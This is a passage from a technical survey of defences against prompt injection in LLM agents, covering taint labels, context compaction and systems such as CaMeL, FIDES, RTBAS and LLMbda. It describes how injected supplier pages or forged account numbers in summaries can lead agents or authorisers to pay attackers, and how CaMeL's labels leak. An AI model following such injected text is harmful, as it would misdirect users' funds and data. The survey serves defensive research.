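The approval prompt also needs to give the user enough detail to judge the request. Microsoft's framework shows the blocked tool and the label that caused the block, and Microsoft calls these approvals coarse. In the supplier task, the user would see that the agent wants to write a file after reading untrusted content, whether the update was correct or contained a false price for bolts. To tell the difference, the user needs the old price, the new price and the page the new price came from.

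Parkinson and colleagues add that the explanation should come from facts the issuer holds, because an injected instruction can influence the agent's own account. They also group requests, so when an agent summarising bug reports in their simulation tries to read 22 private repositories, the owner gets a single question about all 22. The combined request looks much stranger than a request for any one repository would.

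*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* proposes raising the authority of a stored memory only if at least two independent parties support it. This would make a careless approval less dangerous, but a user working alone may have no second party to ask.

### When a summary replaces the conversation

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long conversation approaches the limit, the harness has a model summarise the earlier turns and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. After the agent has read the supplier's page, the summary may repeat the page's claims and even its hidden instruction. Under the definition in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, the summary is tainted because a contaminated model wrote it. But if a harness computes the session's label from the messages still in the context and treats the summary as a new, unmarked message,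 the session is no longer marked as tainted, even if the summary repeats the attacker's text.

Microsoft is considering "compaction-aware label decay", which would make long sessions more usable by letting the restriction weaken after a summary. This would be safe only if something other than the contaminated model had checked that none of the attacker's influence survived in the summary.

*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) measured a related loss of information about where text came from. It studied systems such as Progent, which derive the agent's permissions from the user's request, rather than session taint. These systems must identify which words came from the user, just as a taint rule must identify which words came from outside.

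The researchers recorded 100 automatic compactions in Anthropic's Claude Code and 1,008 in OpenAI's Codex. In all 1,108, the harness inserted the model-written summary as a user message. An authoriser that reads the latest user message therefore treats the summary as the user's own words.

In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. One transaction contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent refuses the payment because the user only asked a question. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, so Progent writes a new policy that permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account. This happened because the summary was inserted as a user message. When Fei and colleagues inserted summaries this way, 16 of 30 policies named the attacker's account, compared with none of 28 when they supplied the same summaries as tool results.

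The problem depends partly on how Fei and colleagues used Progent. Progent's own integrations write one policy at the start of a session, and a later summary can't change it. Fei and colleagues had Progent write a new policy for each request, because the agent completed the second task in 41 of 60 two-task sessions that way, but in only 7 of 60 with a fixed policy.

Attacks worked best when the attacker's text contained only data and no instructions. In another test, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice, which came from the attacker, stated a different account number. After compaction reduced the conversation to a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies that Progent derived from the user's own messages never allowed a payment to the account in the notice. Policies derived from the summary allowed it in 91% of cases with one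 policy-writing model and 59% with another.

Advanced models are good at noticing injected instructions when they write summaries. Two of them flagged the instruction in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details. They rarely flagged a false account number, because it looks just like a real one. Fei and colleagues prove that this is a limit on any authoriser that sees only text:

```
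p_L - p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)
```

Here p_L is the probability that the authoriser accepts a value when a legitimate source wrote the record, and p_A is the same probability when an attacker wrote it. TV measures how much the distributions of the two kinds of text differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. If the attacker imitates a genuine notice perfectly, TV is 0, and the authoriser can't refuse the forgery more often than the real notice. A better summary doesn't change this, so the harness has to record who wrote what.

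Their remedy, the witnessed-request gate, gives the agent and the authoriser different texts:

1. When a user message arrives, the harness attaches a cryptographic tag to it.
2. At compaction, a trusted program copies the tagged messages word for word and records their order. The agent still gets the summary.
3. Before the authoriser writes a policy, the gate checks the tags, the order and whether any message is missing. It passes on only the tagged messages. If a check fails, the agent may not call any tools.

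An attacker can therefore stop the agent from working but can't shape its permissions. Fei and colleagues tested the gate on 40 attacked sessions:

| Source of the policy | What the agent reads | Attacks completed | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
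| User's messages, through the gate | User's messages only | 1 | 26 |
| User's request, without compaction | Full conversation | 2 | 27 |

The gate also withstood eight kinds of attack on the gate itself, over 608 trials. The trials were replayed sessions, and nobody has yet built the gate into a working product.

OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex on 15 October 2026. The model that reviews Codex's actions now attributes summaries to the assistant instead of the user. When Fei and colleagues planted a false payment request in a saved summary, the reviewer approved the payment in 5 of 33 cases before the change and in none afterwards. Fei and colleagues also built a filter on the same principle. It worked as well as the gate while the conversation stayed inside one program, but failed when the messages passed through a file the agent could edit.

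Subagents can lose the origin of text in the same way. In Claude Code, the parent agent writes a subagent's first prompt, and the harness delivers it as a user message. If the parent has read the supplier's page, it can repeat the page's hidden instruction in that prompt, and the subagent will receive the instruction as if it came from the user. Under Parkinson and colleagues' rule, subagents inherit the session's properties, so the restriction would stay in place.

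The gate can't help when the user leaves a decision to a document. If the user asks the agent to make whatever change is requested in the landlord's notice, the account number has to come from the notice, and the authoriser needs another way to check who sent the notice. The gate also treats anything the user pastes into a message as the user's own words. A purchasing clerk who copied the supplier's page into the chat would give its hidden line the highest level of trust.

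## Agent rules that label individual values

Perl can mark values one at a time because each step of a program has a few known inputs. When a script joins `host` to `$name`, the result depends only on those two strings. A call to a language model takes the whole conversation as input. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) therefore give a model's response the combined label of every message and tool description the model received. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes finding a more precise rule as an open problem.

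CaMeL and FIDES avoid tainting the whole session by keeping the supplier's page away from the planning model. Other systems let the model read the page and then estimate whether it mattered.

### CaMeL: a program written before the page arrives

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. As Garby and colleagues describe it, CaMeL refines the dual-LLM pattern by having the planning model write a program from the user's request. An interpreter then runs the program and carries labels from each value to the next.

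For the supplier task, the planning model might write something like this:

```
1  page    = fetch(supplier_url)
2  summary = ask_reader("Summarise the new prices", page)
3  prices  = ask_reader("List part numbers and prices", page)
4  send_email(to=manager, body=summary)
5  write_file("prices", prices)
```

Here `ask_reader` passes text to the pattern's other model, which reads untrusted data but has no tools. Both `summary` and `prices` inherit the page's untrusted label. Line 4 can still run, because the recipient came from the user, but line 5 fails without an endorsement.

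The page's hidden line reaches only the reading model. It can make that model return a false price or a misleading summary, but it can't add another email, because the program is already written. Fixing the program in advance stops many attacks before any label is checked. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack in simulated banking tests. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call or a file read that the program for the user's task would never contain. In the other 47, the program could already contain everything the attack needed, so the defense depended more on labels.

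Writing the program before reading the data works badly when the data has to determine the next step. One of the banking tasks asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With CaMeL's label checks turned off, the planning model wrote a loop with an instruction for each tool, and the file's contents determined which ones ran. Whoever controlled the file therefore controlled the agent, even though the planning model had never read the file.

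A program can also fail partway through. This one sends the email at line 4 and stops at line 5. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that goes through a plan in order and calculates each step's label by combining the labels of its inputs with the label of whatever determined that the step would run. Checking the whole plan first should reveal the forbidden write before the email goes out.

### FIDES: results that the planner doesn't read

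FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose one step at a time. When a tool returns data whose label is more restrictive than the conversation's, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. It can do this field by field, so the model might see an email's trusted date but not its untrusted body.

The supplier task then runs like this:

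1. The planning model fetches the page. FIDES stores the text and puts the name `#fetch_0` in the conversation.
2. The planning model asks an isolated model to summarise `#fetch_0`. FIDES stores the summary as `#query_llm_0`, which is also untrusted.
3. The planning model calls the email tool with the manager's address and `#query_llm_0` as the body. FIDES replaces the name with the text just before the call.

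FIDES checks the decision to call a tool separately from the arguments. At step 3 the conversation contains nothing untrusted, so both the decision and the address are trusted, and the rule can allow an untrusted body. The planning model may also read a variable, but this adds the variable's contents to the conversation and taints everything the model writes afterwards.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They compared it with a basic agent that reads everything. The table shows the percentage of tasks each completed with the model GPT-4o when nobody was attacking:

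| Environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The middle column shows the loss from tainting the whole session, and FIDES recovers part of it everywhere except in travel. Many travel tasks use tools that may run after an untrusted read, so the checks don't reduce the basic agent's completion rate there, while GPT-4o had trouble using FIDES's variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the basic agent rose from 8 percentage points to 16. Current models are stronger still and would probably make fewer mistakes with variables.

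Other failures happen whichever model the agent uses. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, but FIDES correctly blocks payments determined by an untrusted file. AppFence had the same problem when it blocked private data that the user wanted an app to send.

Hiding data can also lead to poor decisions that break no rule. In one task, GPT-4o had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transactions' subject lines were in variables that it didn't open. It judged a transaction suspicious only because the amount was large, and changed the password.

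With the checks off, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. Labelling was easier in this test than it would be in practice. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted whenever at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so their labels covered every attack in the test, while a company has to label its data without knowing where an attack will come from. They also did not count some cases that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks, including ones that changed the text the agent passed on but not its actions, such as a false summary of the supplier's prices.

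### Narrow answers and Perl's captures

Suppose the user wants the agent to update the price file only if the page announces new prices. The planning model then has to learn whether it does. FIDES can have the isolated model answer true or false, use software to prevent any other output, and let the planning model read the answer. The answer carries only one bit, so it can't contain the hidden line.

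FIDES records the type of the answer in its label. It ranks types by how much information they can carry:

```
true/false  →  a choice from a fixed list  →  any text
```

The answer's label is then "untrusted, true/false". The rule for a tool can accept that label and still refuse "untrusted, any text".

Perl and FIDES can both let data through because of its form. In Perl, capturing data with a regular expression removes the taint mark for every later use. FIDES keeps the untrusted mark and checks under each tool's rule whether the data's type is narrow enough. Costa and colleagues don't cite Perl for this, so the similarity doesn't show that FIDES took the idea from Perl.

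A constrained answer can still be wrong. A choice among n options gives the page's author at most log₂ n bits of influence, and one bit is enough to start or cancel a price update. This influence adds up over repeated questions, so twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one number from about a million. Costa and colleagues left constrained answers out of their evaluation because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them, so how well they work hasn't been measured. Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer who sees FIDES accept such a value can't tell a harmless exception from a real leak.

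FIDES also leaves some implicit flows of secrets untracked. It stops the agent from copying a secret into a public message, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls may infer part of the secret. Costa and colleagues argue that full protection would forbid nearly every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything confidential, and they cite TaintDroid as a precedent for this compromise.

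### Estimating which inputs mattered

An agent often reads more than it needs. Suppose a user asks for the current price of bolts, and a search returns a supplier's page and an internal spreadsheet that both list it. The cautious rule marks the answer as untrusted because the agent read the supplier's page, even though the spreadsheet alone was enough.

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, try to drop labels that the answer doesn't need:

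1. The model answers using both documents.
2. The system measures how likely the model would be to give the same answer from the trusted document alone. It uses a score U, which falls as the answer becomes less likely.
3. If the score falls by no more than a set tolerance λ, the model answers again from the trusted document. The system returns only this new answer and labels it trusted.

The test in step 3 is:

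```
U(answer, all documents) - U(answer, trusted documents) ≤ λ
```

If the page contains prices that the spreadsheet lacks, the score drops sharply and the answer stays untrusted. The method therefore helps with incidental reads but not with the supplier task, where the new prices must come from the page.

The estimate is often wrong. In one test, Siddiqui and colleagues gave the system 14 documents of made-up personal details, and it found exactly the right labels for 86% of the questions. It did worse on pairs of reliable and unreliable news articles. Where a better label was possible, it found one 57% of the time with a small Llama 2 model and 39% of the time with a large one.

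The system also dropped labels that the answer needed. This happened in 23% of the cases where it improved a label with the small model, and in 19% with the large one. Asking the model which documents it had used was far less reliable. In the test with made-up details, this gave the right labels for 1.6% of questions with the small model and 12.7% with the large one.

These mistakes make answers worse but not less safe. The model writes the second answer without seeing the dropped document, so an attacker's text in that document can't affect the wording.

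*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to tool calls. Before the agent acts, a screener picks out the parts of the conversation that matter for the next step. RTBAS combines their labels, hides everything with a label more restrictive than the combined one, and then lets the model choose an action. If the action breaks a rule, RTBAS asks the user. In the earlier example, an agent copies prices from an internal spreadsheet and looks up one missing price on the web. RTBAS could hide the web page while the agent writes the other entries, so those writes would still succeed.

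Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One uses another language model to identify which parts matter. The other runs a small open model over the text, measures the attention from each output word to each input word, and feeds the scores to a neural network. The network was right 81% of the time on test data.

On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its rules. Without attacks, it lowered the share of completed tasks by 10% with the judging model and 7.4% with attention scores. It also roughly doubled the time and cost of the banking tasks. RTBAS failed to track one injection because it was in text written by the user, which the researchers had labelled as trusted.

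Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tests of whether RTBAS asks the user before it discloses private data. The paper's written definitions swap the two error rates, but its discussion treats them as follows:

| Method | Asked needlessly | Failed to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every call | 30% | 0% |
| Hide all private data | 0% | 51% |
| RTBAS with a judging model | 8% | 11% |
| RTBAS with attention scores | 16% | 11% |

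RTBAS can fail to ask the user for confirmation without disclosing anything. If the screener wrongly marks a credit card number as irrelevant, RTBAS hides the number and the agent tries to book the flight without it.

Both systems are safe only because they remove the excluded text before the model writes the output they keep. *GIF* (2026) instead measures influence by slightly altering the model's internal representation of each stretch of input and recording how far the output probabilities move. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also suggests replacing fixed labels with graded ones. But if a system clears a mark because the measured influence was small, and keeps the original output, any measurement error lets the attacker's influence through unmarked. A small influence can also change the model's choice when the model is nearly undecided between two suppliers.

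### NeuroTaint: checking the log afterwards

Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, use estimated labels to audit an agent after it has acted. Their system, NeuroTaint, gives each label a confidence score from 0 to 1 and looks for three kinds of flow:

- **Content that reappears.** NeuroTaint compares words and meanings, so it can link a page to an email that paraphrases it.
- **Influence on a decision.** NeuroTaint removes the suspect text or replaces it with something neutral, then asks whether the agent would still have made the same call.
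- **Content that returns later.** NeuroTaint saves labels with the agent's stored memories and restores them when a later session retrieves those memories.

The last check would apply if one session read the supplier's page and wrote a "hold all orders" note that another session then followed. It wouldn't help if the page led the agent to keep an old note, because there would be no new memory to label.

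Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios that they wrote themselves. It found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. An investigator could use a tool with those error rates, but it would be a weak barrier against an attacker who can keep trying, because it missed about one flow in fifteen.

On a combined score for both kinds of error, NeuroTaint reached 0.928 and FIDES 0.522. These scores are little evidence of which system protects an agent better, because the benchmark measures how well a system identifies the text that caused an action, while FIDES is meant to block actions. In one example, a poisoned search result makes the agent send its research to an attacker, and Cai and colleagues count this as a flow that FIDES misses. But in the design that Costa and colleagues describe, reading the search result makes the planning model untrusted, and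 a rule for consequential actions would block the call.

### LLMbda: labels on the conversation too

Garby and colleagues avoid estimates. Their small programming language for agents, LLMbda, puts a label on every value and another on the conversation with the model. A program can create and discard conversations as it runs:

- `fork` copies the conversation, runs part of the program with the copy, then discards the copy and keeps the result.
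- `clear` empties the current conversation.
- `endorse` raises the trust given to a value.

To read the supplier's page, a program forks the conversation, clears the copy and asks the model in that copy to list the prices. The copy and the prices it returns become untrusted, but the main conversation keeps its old label because the page never entered it. This lets a programmer separate planning from reading, a separation that is fixed in the designs of CaMeL and FIDES.

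LLMbda also runs code that the model writes, and that code inherits the label of the conversation it came from. If a conversation includes the supplier's page, everything its code computes is untrusted.

Garby and colleagues proved a noninterference theorem for the language. Take two runs of a program that differ only in their untrusted data, such as two versions of the supplier's page. Ideally, every result labelled trusted would have the same probabilities in both runs. The theorem speaks of probabilities because a model can answer the same prompt in different ways. It allows one exception, which is that the page may influence whether the program finishes. If d₁ and d₂ are the probabilities that each run doesn't finish, then

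```
difference between the trusted results ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2
```

The difference is half the sum of the gaps between the two runs' probabilities for each possible trusted result. If both runs always finish, the probabilities are identical. If one version of the page stops the program 10% of the time and the other never does, the gaps add up to at most 10 percentage points.

The theorem covers every program in the language that doesn't use `endorse`, including programs that the model writes. With `endorse`, untrusted data can influence trusted results, but a second theorem shows that using `endorse` can't release secrets. Garby and colleagues checked the proofs in the proof assistant Lean, using the same interpreter that calls the model. As with Biba's theorem, people still have to label the sources correctly and put checks on the right tools.

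### Leaks in CaMeL

CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and Garby and colleagues found several ways for its labels to disappear. It raises a variable's label only on the branch the program takes, so the untaken-branch trick that defeats simple taint trackers can reveal whether an account balance exceeds a threshold. LLMbda stops a program that tries to change a clean conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret.

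Another leak occurs outside the interpreter. When a program fails, an ordinary Python loop has the planning model try again, and CaMeL doesn't track labels in that loop. Suppose CaMeL blocks a program only if the first binary digit of the balance is 1. Whether the attempt fails reveals that digit. The next attempt can test the second digit, and so on until the whole balance is known. Most information-flow systems tolerate a leak of one bit per run, but the loop allows an unlimited number of runs. CaMeL censors error messages to limit the leak, but without a formal guarantee.

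CaMeL also treats untrusted text as trusted once a program inserts it into a longer string. Perl handles this case correctly, since `"host $name"` is tainted if `$name` is.

The first two leaks require a program with an unusual structure, and CaMeL's planning model normally writes the program before any attacker's text arrives. CaMeL is therefore closer to Perl's taint mode, which is designed for honest programmers, than to TaintDroid. The string flaw is more worrying in practice because a program written without malicious intent could easily trigger it.

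### Results on the banking tasks

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in LLMbda and ran it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. Randori handles failed programs differently from CaMeL. Its planning model first tests its program on an artificial bank account, where every response is trusted, and runs it on the real data only once it works.

They also reran CaMeL. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack:

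| System | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0 | 64.6 |
| Randori without endorsement | Not reported | 54.2 |
| CaMeL without label checks | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| CaMeL with label checks | 37.5 | 37.5 |

Turning on CaMeL's checks cut the number of tasks it completed by about half. Randori, whose checks were always on, did about as well as CaMeL with its checks off. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

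Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent had endorsed the file. Without endorsement, the attack failed, but the user's legitimate payment would have failed too.

The comparison favours Randori because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's rules and allows its planning model to write `endorse` into its own programs. Bugzilla's programmers used `trick_taint` in much the same way, and one reviewer insisted on a written reason for each call. Randori's model writes its endorsements before it reads untrusted data, so an attacker can't request an endorsement, but nothing prevents the model from endorsing too much.

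The attacks were also too weak to show much benefit from labels. Among attacked runs that finished, CaMeL resisted the attack in all 588 with its label checks on and in all but 5 of 622 with them off. On this benchmark, the checks prevented a handful of attacks and made half of the user's tasks fail. The tests used a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who knew the defence might succeed more often when the checks are off.

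TypeGuard, the system from *Language-Based Agent Control*, loses tasks this way too, like CaMeL. Garby and colleagues cite results in which it completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its rules and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's designers concluded that many of the tasks involve flows that no secure policy would allow.

### Can value-level labels do more than session labels?

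Vassena, Russo and colleagues (2019) proved in *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back* that, for ordinary programs, labels on individual values and a single label on a whole session are equally expressive, although labels on values look more precise. They defined one small language that labels every value and another that keeps a single label for the running program and raises it whenever the program reads something more sensitive. They showed how to translate any program from either language into the other without changing what it does or losing precision.

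Each direction has a condition. To match value-level labels, the language with a single label needs a way to limit how far taint spreads. Vassena and colleagues use a command called `toLabeled`, which works in three steps:

1. It runs part of the program separately and lets the label rise there.
2. It puts the result in a sealed container marked with the raised label.
3. It restores the main program's old label.

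The main program can pass the container on without being tainted, but opening it raises the program's label. For the other direction, the language with labelled values needs a command that marks everything computed in part of a program. This command is easy to add.

A single model conversation doesn't meet the condition for matching value-level labels. Once the supplier's page is in the context, the model can't return to its earlier state, and everything it writes afterwards may depend on the page. Asking the model to ignore the page doesn't restore the old label.

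The harness can meet the condition by using more than one conversation. LLMbda's `fork` does much the same job as `toLabeled`, as do FIDES's variables combined with its isolated model. Vassena and colleagues weren't writing about language models, so applying their result here is an inference. The approach also depends on the separate conversation leaving no stored data behind. If the model provider saves memories from one conversation and adds them to the next, content from the page can reach the main conversation without its label.

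An agent's precision therefore depends more on how the harness divides work among conversations than on whether it labels sessions or values. If the harness shows one model everything, labeling every value is no more precise than tainting the whole session. Even with only session labels, a harness can safely send the supplier's summary if a separate session reads the page and the main session passes the result on without reading it.
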